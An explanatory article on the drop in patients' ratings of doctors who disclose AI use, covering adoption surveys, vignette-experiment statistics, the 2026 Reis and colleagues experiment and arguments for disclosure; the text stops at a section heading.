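# The trust penalty for doctors who say they use AI

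## How doctors use AI and how researchers measure patients' reactions

The AI-use penalty is the drop in how people rate a doctor when they learn that the doctor uses artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers study it mainly through experiments with fictional doctors, such as one that Reis and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. The penalty matters for disclosure, a clinic's decision about whether and how to tell patients or the public that AI plays a part in care. Much depends on what the AI does, because a doctor who "uses AI" may use it to take notes during visits or to suggest a diagnosis.

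### What the software does

Patients are best placed to notice AI when doctors use it to take notes. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* describes how the Cleveland Clinic introduced an AI scribe. With consent, the software records the conversation between patient and clinician. A language model turns the recording into a draft note in the patient's record, and the clinician reviews, edits and signs it. The review matters because the drafts contain mistakes. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners (GPs) in August 2025 for *Ambient AI in primary care*. Of the 141 who used a scribe, 32% found errors often or always, and 14% judged the errors significant to critical.

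Other software drafts replies to messages patients send through a clinic's online portal, for the doctor to correct and send. Doctors also use AI to look up evidence by typing a clinical question and getting a short answer with references. In radiology, programs mark possible tumours or fractures on a scan. Risk models run in the background of a hospital's record system and estimate risks such as how likely a patient is to develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or to return soon after discharge.

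Some AI software suggests a diagnosis or a treatment. The Axios newsletter *Future of Health Care* (2026) described such uses in March as promising but much riskier than using AI to save time on research and paperwork. It also reported that ECRI, a patient safety organisation, and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices had put AI in diagnosis at the top of their list of concerns for 2026.

Clinical decision support is software that gives a doctor information, risk estimates or suggestions about a patient. Using it to look something up can be very close to taking its advice. Anupam Jena, a professor of health care policy at Harvard, described the typical query to NBC News in May 2026, in a report that beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool* excerpts. Doctors describe a particular patient, with a condition and perhaps other illnesses, and ask "what's the right treatment?"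 A patient might see this as asking a computer what to do, even if the doctor could honestly call it a literature search.

### How many doctors use it

The largest count comes from a study that Jena and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* on 15 October 2026. They analysed the questions that some 950,000 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had put to OpenEvidence, a platform for looking up medical evidence, since January 2024. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 by June 2026. Of the questions, 51.9% were about clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and 13.9% were about diagnosis.

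Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), an essay on the same paper, reports that the clinicians sent about 271 million questions, or roughly 285 each. The share of questions outside the clinician's own field ranged from 35% to 88% across specialties and was highest in emergency medicine. Relative to their share of the workforce, physicians within ten years of graduation used the platform most.

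These numbers cover only the use of one product. Jena and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were right or whether patients did better as a result. *OpenEvidence (2026)*, a French-language summary for doctors, points out that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and that the JAMA Network licenses content to the platform. Company representatives gave NBC News a higher figure, saying that about 650,000 US doctors, almost two-thirds of the total, actively use the platform. The *JAMA* data contain 556,200 physicians over the whole two and a half years.

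Surveys give a fuller picture of the ways doctors use AI. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) collected responses from 1,692 US doctors in January and February. Of those who answered the question about their own practice, 72% said they use AI for at least one task. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offers, so 72% is the safer number. Axios relied on the headline figure when it reported that only 19% of doctors do not use AI at work. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) asked hospitals similar questions and analysed 2,203 replies from 2025 in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*.

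| Use | Doctors who use it, early 2026 (American Medical Association) | Hospitals that use it, 2025 (Richwine and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking up evidence (summaries of research and standards of care) | 39% | – |
| Note-taking | 28% (visit notes, charts or billing codes) | 73% (recording of visits) |
| Drafting messages to patients | 19% | 42% |
| Reading images | – | 55% |
| Estimating inpatients' risks | – | 70% |
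| Suggesting a diagnosis | 17% | – |
| Recommending treatments | – | 41% |

The surveys' figures for note-taking, 28% and 73%, differ because the surveys count different things. A hospital can report a tool that few of its doctors use. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors (2026)* uses an even broader count. Its figure of 62.6%, for hospitals on the widely used Epic record system, includes every hospital whose parent health system had installed an AI scribe or was installing one. Doctors who have a scribe may also leave it off. In Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, which covers more than 1,800 clinicians with scribes, only 32% used them in more than half of their visits.

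These figures go out of date quickly. In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, 13% of doctors used AI to summarise research, a third of the present share. In November 2026 Doximity, a professional network that offers US clinicians its own AI tools, published a survey in which more than half of US physicians said they use AI daily. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* that their use is spreading from administrative tasks to clinical questions. Britain was well behind on scribes in 2025, when 14% of the GPs in the survey by Blease and colleagues used one and another 39% intended to.

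### How patients find out

A patient may learn about a doctor's use of AI from an advertisement, before choosing a doctor. A practice's website might promise "AI-supported care" or care without AI. At that point the patient has no relationship with the doctor and can easily go elsewhere.

Notices and consent forms reach people who are already patients. One GP told Blease and colleagues that there were notices "throughout the practice, and on consulting room doors", as well as on the desks. Doctors can also disclose AI use in a line at the foot of a message, saying that software drafted the text and a doctor checked it. Or they can mention it in the consultation, which lets the patient ask what the program does and say no. Of the 141 British scribe users, 63% routinely asked for consent, and most of those who asked said that a tenth of their patients or fewer declined. Another GP saw no reason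 to ask, because "it is just a scribing tool", no different from the Dictaphone that doctors have long used for referral letters.

The remaining way for patients to learn that AI was used is to find out after their care is over, when it is too late to object. For example, a patient may work it out from an oddly worded visit note or a news story.

How patients are likely to find out depends on the kind of use. An AI scribe needs a microphone in the room, so the subject tends to come up. A doctor can consult OpenEvidence on a phone between appointments without patients seeing any sign of it. Looking up evidence is the most common use among US doctors and probably the one their patients hear least about. Doctors are not pressing for disclosure rules either. When the American Medical Association asked them which of seven regulatory steps would most increase their trust in AI and their readiness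 to adopt it, further requirements to disclose AI use to patients came last on average.

### How a vignette experiment works

In a vignette experiment, the researcher writes a short invented situation in two or more versions, assigns each participant to one version at random, and asks everyone the same questions. The researcher can then compare answers between versions, which isn't possible when people are simply asked whether they would trust a doctor who uses AI. Answers to that direct question would also reflect opinions about AI in general.

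Suppose that 200 adults read about Dr Marsh, a family doctor with twelve years' experience who is taking new patients. A computer picks 100 of them at random to read a version with one more sentence, "Dr Marsh uses AI in her work." The other 100 are in the control condition, which means they read the version without that sentence, for comparison. Everybody then rates Dr Marsh's competence from 1 (not at all competent) to 7 (extremely competent). The control group's average is 5.6 and the AI group's is 5.0, so the AI-use penalty is 0.6 points.

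Random assignment lets the researcher attribute the difference in ratings to the sentence about AI, because the two groups should differ only by chance in age, health, schooling or interest in technology. With 200 people, those chance differences can still affect the result. If individual ratings typically lie about 1.2 points from their group's average (the standard deviation), the 95% margin of error puts the true penalty between roughly 0.3 and 0.9 points.

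Researchers use scales of different lengths, often 5 or 7 points, and a drop of 0.6 means more on the shorter one. To compare studies they divide the difference between the averages by the standard deviation. The result is Cohen's d:

d = (5.6 − 5.0) / 1.2 = 0.5

Researchers conventionally follow the statistician Jacob Cohen in calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though these labels are loose. If ratings follow a bell curve, then at d = 0.5 a randomly chosen member of the control group will rate Dr Marsh higher than a randomly chosen member of the AI group about 64% of the time. At d = 0.2 the figure is 56%, and with no effect it would be 50%. So even with a medium effect, many people who read about the AI still rate Dr Marsh higher than many in the control group do.

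The choice of control condition can change the result as much as anything in the AI version. Suppose a third group reads that Dr Marsh never uses AI and rates her at 5.8. Measured against that group, the penalty grows to 0.8 points (d = 0.67), even though the AI-using doctor's rating hasn't changed. Part of the larger gap comes from people rating a doctor more highly for not using AI.

Researchers seldom ask only about a doctor's competence. Psychologists treat warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether someone is able) as two basic dimensions on which people judge one another. In many vignette studies, researchers also ask participants whether they would book an appointment or follow the doctor's advice. Those answers are stated intentions, meaning what people say they would do. In the example, Dr Marsh is fictional, so participants never have to act on their answers by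 finding another doctor.

### Planned and unplanned analyses

A data set like this one allows many more comparisons than the one it was built for. The researcher could look only at women or at people with a chronic illness, or could drop everyone who finished in under a minute. With enough attempts, some comparison will show a difference by chance. The standard safeguard is preregistration. Before collecting data, the researcher files a date-stamped plan in a public registry, fixing the hypothesis, the number of participants, the grounds for excluding anyone and the main comparison. A preregistered analysis follows this plan. An exploratory analysis is one the plan did not include, usually because the idea came later. Exploratory analyses are legitimate and often useful, but their results need to be confirmed in new data.

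By convention, researchers treat a difference as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Even if the sentence about AI lowered everybody's rating by exactly the same amount, whatever their age, income or politics, a researcher who made 20 independent comparisons between subgroups would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "significant" difference in the penalty. With ten comparisons, the chance would be 40%. A researcher who then wrote up only the striking difference, perhaps with a plausible explanation, would be reporting a result of chance.

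One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests a result's p-value must be below 0.25%. Blease and colleagues used this correction when they examined which GPs had taken up scribes. Doctors aged 56 or over made up 10% of users and 19% of non-users, a difference that remained statistically significant after the correction. The researchers still called their subgroup analyses exploratory and advised caution because the sample was modest.

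The other difficulty is sample size. If Dr Marsh's 200 readers are split into younger and older halves, each penalty is estimated by comparing 50 people with 50. The two penalties would have to differ by about 0.67 points for the difference to be significant, which is more than the whole penalty of 0.6. A study that small will miss most real differences between young and old, and any significant difference is likely to be an overestimate. Testing each half separately can also mislead. The penalty may be significant among the young and fall just short among the old while the two are nearly the same size, so the researcher has to test the difference between them. A reliable answer requires a second experiment that names the subgroup in advance and recruits enough people from it. Detecting a difference half as large requires about four times as many people.

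## The October 2026 experiment and its results

In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested how US adults react to a family doctor whose advertisement mentions AI. They wanted to know whether the AI-use penalty extends to intentions such as booking an appointment, and whether it depends on the demographics of the doctor and of the person judging. Before collecting data, they preregistered their hypotheses, analysis plan and target sample size.

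### The participants

The researchers collected the data in November 2025 through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in studies. They used its "representative sample" option, which fills quotas so that participants roughly match the US adult population in age, gender and race.

The researchers calculated that they needed 800 people in eight groups of 100, and recruited 1,200 to allow for dropouts and uneven groups. Two groups of 100 give a study an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d = 0.4. The statistical tutorial *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* gives the same figure. The plan was generous because it allowed for comparisons between any two of the eight groups, while the main comparison pooled four groups on each side. It compared everyone who read that the doctor uses AI with everyone who read that the doctor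 never does.

At the end of the survey, participants had to identify the doctors' gender, their age range (25–45 or 45–65), and what the advertisements had stated about AI. The researchers excluded anyone who got any of the three wrong, which removed 170 people (14%) and left 1,030 for the analysis.

Leaving out people who fail a check can distort a result. Nakamura and Imai (2026) warn in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* of substantial bias when a check comes after the treatment, because the treatment may affect who passes. Suppose people who dislike AI remember a line about it, while people who don't care forget it. Removing those who forgot would leave too many people who dislike AI, and the penalty would look larger than it is. Reis and colleagues dealt with this by repeating their analyses on the full sample, including those who had failed a check,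 and the results were "virtually identical". Random assignment is intact in the full sample, so the exclusions can't explain the main findings.

The analysis included 1,030 people, of whom 520 were women and 487 were men. Their average age was 46.9. 674 described themselves as White, 123 as Black, 96 as Hispanic and 72 as Asian. The group was well educated, as 61% had a university degree, and Prolific's quotas do not correct for that.

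### What participants saw

The researchers presented the task to participants as market research to find the most suitable advertisement for a medical practice, and revealed its real purpose only at the end. Each participant saw three advertisements for family doctors, one White, one Black and one Asian, in random order. Each advertisement stayed on screen for 20 seconds before the questions appeared.

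The researchers made portraits of fictional doctors with Google's image generator Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and gave them common American first names and surnames typical of each racial group. Every advertisement also included a statement that the doctor either uses AI tools for diagnostics and therapy or never uses them.

The experiment had a 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 design. The AI statement had two versions, the doctors were women or men, and they were younger or older. A computer randomly assigned each participant to one of the eight combinations, which all three of that participant's doctors shared. For example, one person might see three older women who use AI, and another three younger men who never do. Only the doctors' race varied within a participant's set. If the researchers had varied race between participants too, they would have needed 24 groups, or 2,400 people at 100 per group.

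Each participant saw only one of the two statements, so nobody saw both a doctor who uses AI and one who avoids it. A participant shown both would easily have guessed the study's purpose and might have adjusted their answers to suit it. The penalty therefore comes entirely from comparing the answers of different people.

The statement concerned diagnosis and treatment, where a mistake could do the most harm, and participants did not learn what the tools were or whether the doctor checked their output. The advertised doctor was also unusual, since only 17% of doctors in the American Medical Association's survey from early 2026 said they use AI to suggest a diagnosis. The other version, which said the doctor "never" uses AI, gave the researchers a clear baseline, but some of the difference between the two may be a reward for avoiding AI rather than a penalty for using it.

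### What the researchers asked

After each advertisement, participants rated the doctor on 13 qualities. Seven made up the warmth score: trustworthiness, empathy, warmth, friendliness, good intentions, good nature and sincerity. The competence score averaged the other six: competence, confidence, capability, efficiency, intelligence and skilfulness.

Participants then rated their agreement with five statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements were about choosing this doctor for their next appointment, recommending the doctor to a friend or relative, following the doctor's treatment plan, booking again after a first visit, and seeking a second opinion on a diagnosis or plan. Finally, they entered the longest journey they would make to the practice (in minutes), the highest fee they would pay, and the longest they would wait to be seen (in days). Because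 few people know what is normal for these, the researchers supplied the same typical values in every version.

People who rated a doctor highly on one quality in a set tended to do so on the rest. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of questions ranks people, was 0.97 out of a maximum of 1 for both warmth and competence. With seven questions, an alpha that high implies an average correlation of about 0.8 between any two of them. The scores are therefore very reliable, but they probably reflect a general liking for the doctor at least as much as separate judgements about qualities such as friendliness and sincerity.

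### The ten results

Participants who read that the doctor uses AI gave less favourable answers on all ten outcomes.

| Outcome | Direction when the doctor uses AI | F | Error df | Partial eta squared | Cohen's d (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth | lower | 38.51 | 1,022 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Competence | lower | 57.30 | 1,022 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Would choose for next appointment | lower | 79.40 | 1,022 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
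| Would recommend to friend or relative | lower | 60.26 | 1,022 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Would follow treatment plan | lower | 82.84 | 1,022 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Would book again | lower | 71.69 | 1,022 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Would seek second opinion | higher | 30.87 | 1,022 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Travel time accepted | lower | 31.71 | 1,007 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Price accepted | lower | 11.76 | 1,008 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Waiting time accepted | lower | 21.59 | 1,009 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

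The F value comes from an analysis of variance, a standard method for comparing group averages. It compares the variation between the groups with the variation among people within them. If the AI statement made no difference, F would be about 1 on average and would exceed 3.85 only 5% of the time. The smallest F in the table is 11.76. The error degrees of freedom (error df) are the number of participants minus the number of groups, which here is 1,030 minus 8, or 1,022.

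Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in answers that goes with the AI statement, after allowing for the other features of the advertisements. For following the treatment plan it is 0.07, or about 7%. The rest goes with everything else that makes people answer differently, including their general opinion of doctors and how readily they give high ratings.

Because they tested ten outcomes, Reis and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA* (Cramer, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues, 2015) recommends as one of several remedies. The procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The researcher ranks the p-values and compares the smallest of ten with 0.005, the next with 0.01, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. Nine of the p-values were below 0.001 and the tenth, for price,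 was 0.001, so all ten would also have passed the stricter Bonferroni correction.

Still, the ten results in the table are not independent confirmations, because the same people gave all the answers in one sitting, about the same three doctors. Someone who dislikes a doctor will probably rate that doctor lower on everything.

The last three outcomes have fewer degrees of freedom because the researchers excluded some extreme answers. One participant was prepared to travel for more than 10,000 minutes, or about a week. The researchers dropped answers more than three standard deviations from the average for the version concerned, then removed two people whose average travel times were 167 and 333 minutes when everybody else's were below 70. They disclose that they had not preregistered these exclusions, and they give the results without the exclusions in a supplement. The seven rating outcomes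 needed no such exclusions, so they are stronger evidence.

### From F values to Cohen's d

The F values show that the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but an F value grows with the number of participants and so is a poor guide to size. Cohen's d is better. With one comparison between two groups, F is the square of the statistic t, and Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives d as approximately 2t divided by the square root of the number of participants. Using the error degrees of freedom for the number of participants gives:

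d ≈ 2 × √(F / error df)

For following the treatment plan, the outcome with the largest F:

d ≈ 2 × √(82.84 / 1,022) = 2 × 0.285 = 0.57

The same calculation gives 2 × √(38.51 / 1,022) = 0.39 for warmth and 2 × √(11.76 / 1,008) = 0.22 for the price participants would pay.

One can also calculate d from partial eta squared, as about 2 × √(η² / (1 − η²)). *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* explains this conversion and warns that the doubling is correct only when the two groups consist of different people. If the same people had rated both kinds of doctor, doubling would make d twice as large as it should be. Here each participant read only one of the AI statements, so the doubling is right. Starting from F avoids a small rounding error, since a partial eta squared rounded to 0.07 would give a d of 0.55 instead of 0.57.

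With around 515 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on these values is about ±0.12. The true value for following the treatment plan is therefore likely between 0.44 and 0.69 for similar people viewing similar advertisements.

A d of 0.57 also translates into a probability, as in the example of Dr Marsh. If answers follow a bell curve, there is about a 66% chance that a randomly chosen person who read "never uses AI" is more willing to follow the doctor's plan than a randomly chosen person who read "uses AI". This figure comes from dividing d by the square root of 2, which gives 0.40, and looking up the share of a standard bell curve that lies below that point. The chance is 61% for warmth and 56% for price, though the price figure is rough because sums of money rarely follow a bell curve.

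So the same result can sound small (7% of the variation) or substantial (two pairs in three). Lakens recommends judging a d against other effects in the literature. The tutorial puts the average effect in psychology at about d = 0.4. By that standard, the effect on warmth is about average, the effect on following a treatment plan is larger than average, and the effect on price is about half the average.

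### Why the values of d are somewhat too high

The design raises every d in the table because each participant rated three doctors and the AI groups are compared on the average of those ratings. Averages vary less from person to person than single ratings do, since a portrait that one person happens to dislike counts for only a third of the score. The gap between the groups stays the same, but dividing it by a smaller standard deviation gives a larger d.

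Brand, Bradley and colleagues used simulated data to demonstrate the problem. The estimated effects grew considerably as they increased the number of trials or questions in each average. The growth was smaller when a person's answers correlated with one another, because a second answer that resembles the first adds little new information.

How much the averaging matters depends on how similarly people rated their three doctors. If r is the correlation between two ratings by the same person, the standard deviation of an average of three ratings is √((1 + 2r) / 3) times that of a single rating. With r = 0.8, the factor is 0.93, and a d of 0.57 for the average corresponds to 0.53 for one advertisement. With r = 0.5, the factor is 0.82, and the d for one advertisement is 0.47. The three doctors shared a gender, an age group and an AI statement, so r is probably nearer 0.8 and the correction small.

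Both the d of 0.57 and the 66% compare people's average answers across three advertisements. If 0.57 differs from the d in an experiment where people rated a single doctor once, part of the difference may therefore come from the averaging. For a single advertisement, the chance would be about 63% to 65% rather than 66%.

### The doctor's age, gender and race

Reis and colleagues had expected the doctor's characteristics might matter. Earlier research had found that patients' ratings of doctors vary with the doctor's race, gender and age even when AI plays no part. For instance, a statement about AI might have hurt a young doctor more than an old one, or a woman more than a man.

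There was no reliable sign that the penalty differed between kinds of doctor. The smallest p-value for any such difference was 0.028, and the threshold after correcting for ten outcomes was 0.005. Testing three characteristics on ten outcomes takes at least 30 tests, so one or two results below 0.05 would be expected by chance.

This is weaker than a finding that the penalty is the same for all doctors. By a rough calculation, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.35 between the penalty for women and the penalty for men. If the penalty on following a treatment plan were 0.47 for men and 0.67 for women, the study would probably have missed the difference. Reis and colleagues report that their design was more sensitive than this, but even their figure (an effect of f = 0.05) corresponds to a difference of 0.2 between the two penalties. They can rule out with some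 confidence that the penalty falls mostly on one gender or one age group.

The researchers also examined how the penalty varied with participants' characteristics, in analyses they had not preregistered. The penalty was larger among people under 45 on nine of the ten outcomes. On warmth, it also depended on the combination of the doctor's race and the participant's. White and Asian participants penalised White doctors most for using AI, whereas Black participants penalised Asian doctors most.

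The statistical evidence for this pattern is weak (F = 2.47, p = 0.044, partial eta squared = 0.01). The researchers did not correct the p-value for the number of tests. Combining three characteristics of the doctor, three of the participant and ten outcomes gives 90 possible tests, and four or five of those would fall below 0.05 by chance alone. If the researchers had applied the correction they used for their main results, a lone p-value of 0.044 would have missed the threshold by a wide margin.

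The groups were also small. Only 72 participants described themselves as Asian and 123 as Black, so about 36 Asian and 60 Black participants saw each AI statement. Reis and colleagues kept the images of the doctors similar but not identical. Lighting varied a little, and some images showed a second person in the background. The effect of such a difference could be mistaken for an effect of the doctor's race.

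White participants penalised White doctors most, which does not fit the idea that people are simply more forgiving towards doctors of their own race. Reis and colleagues suggest that AI use may magnify existing differences in trust between people of different backgrounds. They add that they did not measure this, and that showing each participant all three doctors may have contributed to the result. There is little reason to act on the result until somebody repeats the experiment with larger groups.

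### Trust, patients and following advice

The researchers did not directly measure whether patients trust doctors less, or follow their advice less, when the doctors use AI.

The warmth score included trustworthiness as one of seven qualities, and the main results do not separate it from the other six. Psychologists who study stereotypes usually count "trustworthy" as a sign of warmth because it concerns a person's intentions. *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes* describes more recent work that divides warmth into morality (honest, sincere, trustworthy) and sociability (open, friendly, likeable), and finds that morality matters more in the impressions people form. The experiment's score combines the two, so a doctor could lose points for seeming dishonest or just for seeming less friendly, though patients have much more reason to worry about dishonesty.

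Reis and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers define trust differently, as an overall judgement combining warmth and competence. The experiment is better evidence of a loss of trust under that definition, since both fell. An earlier advertisement experiment by Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Kunde, *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, measured trustworthiness separately and also found a drop. "Trust penalty" is a fair name for the finding if readers understand that it is not a score on a trust scale.

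The participants were not these doctors' patients either. They knew the doctors only from an advertisement, and whether the doctor used AI was one of the few facts in it. Reis and colleagues expect the statement about AI to matter less in practice, where people know more about the doctor. A patient may have friends who recommend the doctor, or may remember how the doctor handled an earlier illness.

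A line about AI in an advertisement may damage trust in an unfamiliar doctor more than in a familiar one, and some focus group evidence also fits this idea. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said that their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI, and some saw it as a sign that the doctor was keeping up to date. Long relationships contributed to this trust. But the participants were answering a direct question in a group discussion, and people are not always good at predicting their own reactions, so the contrast with the experiment is suggestive at best.

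The online panel is a separate reason for doubt, because people on Prolific are probably more at ease with digital technology than the average American. These participants also reported fairly positive attitudes to AI, but the researchers asked about attitudes after the advertisements, so the answers may partly reflect what people had just read. If the participants were not hostile to AI beforehand, the penalty is more striking.

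*Public opinion trends in American society* describes two further weaknesses of panels that people sign up for themselves. Some members take so many surveys that they may no longer answer as others would, and AI programs can pose as participants. A researcher named Westwood found that even a fairly basic bot passes nearly all the common filters, so the three questions at the end of this survey would have stopped few of them. The effect of bots on the penalty is hard to predict. Those that answer at random would shrink it, while those that imitate what people are supposed to think about AI could inflate it. Nothing in the published results suggests that bots were a problem here, and random assignment would spread them across both versions of the advertisement.

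The largest effect in the table is on following the treatment plan, which is also the outcome furthest from anything participants experienced. They had no illness, and the advertised doctor had not examined them or proposed a treatment. They rated how far they agreed that they would follow a plan they could only imagine, so a 4 instead of a 5 does not mean that someone refused a medicine. The booking question is closer to real life, since people do choose family doctors from advertisements and websites, but it also measures only a stated intention.

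The portraits are a smaller worry. Reis and colleagues admit that some participants may have noticed that the images were AI-generated. In an advertisement for a doctor who never uses AI tools, such a portrait might have looked odd and reduced goodwill toward the doctor, which would make the measured penalty too small. The portraits might equally have made AI more noticeable in both versions, and the experiment gives no way to tell.

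### What the researchers advise

Reis and colleagues think clinics should weigh patients' reactions alongside gains in performance and efficiency when deciding whether to adopt AI. They suggest that a clinic might soften the penalty by stressing the doctor's responsibility, shared decisions and the benefit to the patient when it explains AI use. They also suggest that training programmes for doctors who use AI could teach them how to respond to patients' concerns, especially those of younger adults.

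This advice is reasonable, but it does not follow from the data. Every AI-using doctor in the experiment made the same kind of bare statement. To test whether a better explanation helps, the researchers would have needed a third version of the advertisement, perhaps one saying that the doctor checks every suggestion and makes the final decision. They also did not test why people reacted as they did. They suggest that people take AI use as a sign that the doctor is "outsourcing" clinical judgement. If that is right, stressing the doctor's responsibility should help, but it may do very little if people doubt that the tools work.

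The authors write that, given the limits of current AI systems, "a healthy skepticism" about AI in health care is appropriate and their advice is not a call for "blind trust". They do not seek to eliminate the penalty at all costs.

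## The case for always telling patients

Supporters of full disclosure hold that doctors who use AI should always tell their patients, even if keeping quiet would avoid lower ratings and a loss of trust. Surgeons already describe the risks of an operation, although some patients then refuse it.

### Autonomy and the imbalance of power

The argument starts from informed consent, the rule that competent adults decide what doctors may do to them and need the relevant facts to decide. In a survey paper covered by Healio's *Most patients want to be notified about use of AI* (2024), Jodyn Platt of the University of Michigan and colleagues call notification "central to data privacy laws and informed consent".

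A patient who books with Dr Marsh, the family doctor in the earlier example, agrees to let Dr Marsh examine her, write down what she says and recommend a treatment. She hasn't agreed to let software record the conversation or supply the recommendation. She may not mind, but some patients do. One does not want a company to hold a recording of her talking about an abortion, and another wants a second opinion whenever a program has suggested the diagnosis. Dr Marsh can't tell in advance which patients will mind, so she can protect their choice only by telling everyone.

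Worries like the first are plausible. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, warn that misuse of data on fertility or abortion can expose patients to discrimination or prosecution. They add that a chatbot can steer someone towards a choice without making a factual error, through the way it frames the options. Patients must therefore know when they are dealing with a machine and how to reach a qualified person. But this requirement concerns chatbots, and extending it to software that only the doctor sees takes a further argument.

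Another argument is that doctors have more power than patients over how AI is used. The doctor chooses the software, knows roughly what it does and gains from the time it saves. The patient bears the risk of a mistake and usually cannot see the software. If doctors had to mention AI only when they thought it mattered, the decision would rest with the person who has the most to gain from silence. The October experiment strengthens this worry, since any clinic that reads it learns that it may lose bookings by including a line about AI.

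The autonomy argument could also require doctors to tell patients whenever they consult textbooks, phone colleagues or rely on automated laboratory machines, yet hardly anyone thinks doctors wrong their patients by not mentioning these things. Supporters can reply that patients expect these practices, so silence does not mislead them, whereas many patients still picture a doctor who works without AI. That is a good answer for now, but it implies that the duty to tell patients will weaken as AI becomes as familiar as a blood-test analyser, which is awkward for those who think doctors should always disclose its use.

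People who work with medical AI disagree about whether to tell patients when it plays a part in their care. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reports on three focus groups with 19 people at the Texas Medical Center in Houston in mid-2025, in which clinicians and patient advocates differed on this question. Only two of the 19 were patient advocates, so the study cannot show how common either view is.

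### Trust that depends on silence

Supporters of disclosure also question whether the trust a clinic protects by keeping quiet is worth having. Trust helps patients when it leads them to rely on doctors who deserve it. If a patient would trust Dr Marsh less on learning how she works, the patient's trust rests partly on a false picture of her. That trust may be convenient for both of them, but it doesn't help the patient tell a good doctor from a bad one. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives a similar reason for telling people they are talking to a machine, which is that they can then "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly".

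One objection to disclosure is that if the software makes Dr Marsh a better doctor, a patient who trusts her less for using it is mistaken, and silence would have preserved well-placed trust. Supporters can answer this without settling whether patients are wrong. They can say that a doctor who thinks a patient is mistaken should explain why, as she would with a patient who distrusts vaccines, and that withholding the fact takes the decision out of the patient's hands.

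The penalty itself is also a reason to tell patients. Participants in the experiment by Reis and colleagues were less willing to book with a doctor who uses AI for diagnosis and treatment. If the information changes which doctor people would choose, it is hard to argue that it doesn't concern them. It even seems to pass the test of materiality, which is whether a fact would matter to a reasonable patient's decision. However, the evidence covers only this kind of use, and applying it to note-taking or appointment scheduling would be a guess.

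### What the public says it wants

The best recent figures on what Americans want come from a Pew Research Center survey, reported in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026). Pew, a polling organisation in Washington, questioned 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. The results represent the US adult population, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

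The main question in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) was how important it is that a doctor or other provider "tells you if they are using artificial intelligence (AI) in your healthcare". 44% chose "extremely important" and 27% "very important", which add up to the published 72% before rounding. Another 16% said "somewhat", 7% said "not too" or "not at all", and 6% were not sure.

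Pew also asked about half the sample (1,737 people) whether a provider or their office "should tell you if artificial intelligence (AI) is being used" for each of six tasks.

| Task | Yes | No | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysing scans | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% | 9% |
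| Ordering prescription refills | 64% | 25% | 10% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | 33% | 10% |

People clearly distinguish between tasks, but a majority wants to know about every one of them. This supports always telling patients more than it supports the rival positions, which would not require notice for the tasks in the bottom rows. Both questions are weak, though, because they didn't ask respondents to weigh a notice against a longer appointment or a pile of other notices. Even without those drawbacks, a third of respondents could do without a notice about scheduling.

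The wish to be told is widespread but varies by age, race and ethnicity. The share answering "extremely" or "very" to Pew Research Center's main question rises from 68% among adults under 30 to 76% among those 65 or over. For diagnosis, 86% of White adults wanted their provider to tell them about AI use, compared with 72% of Hispanic and 64% of Black adults. Part of the gap between Black and White adults comes from uncertainty, since 15% of Black adults were not sure, compared with 7% of White adults.

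Many people want a say in whether AI is used in their care, beyond being told about it. Yam and colleagues report that 53% thought they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care. 63% wanted more say, and 21% were comfortable with what they had. Verasight's *Many Americans want permission before AI is used in their healthcare* describes an earlier survey, of 1,000 US adults in November 2025, about clinical uses such as diagnosis and choosing treatments. In that survey, 54% wanted to give permission each time, 32% wanted only to be notified each time, and 14% wanted neither. On that evidence, a duty to tell patients is the moderate position, because most people would also require their permission.

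The majority's wish to be told weakens one excuse for not telling patients, that they would rather not hear about it, although it does not by itself create a moral duty to tell them.

### Whether concealment costs more in the end

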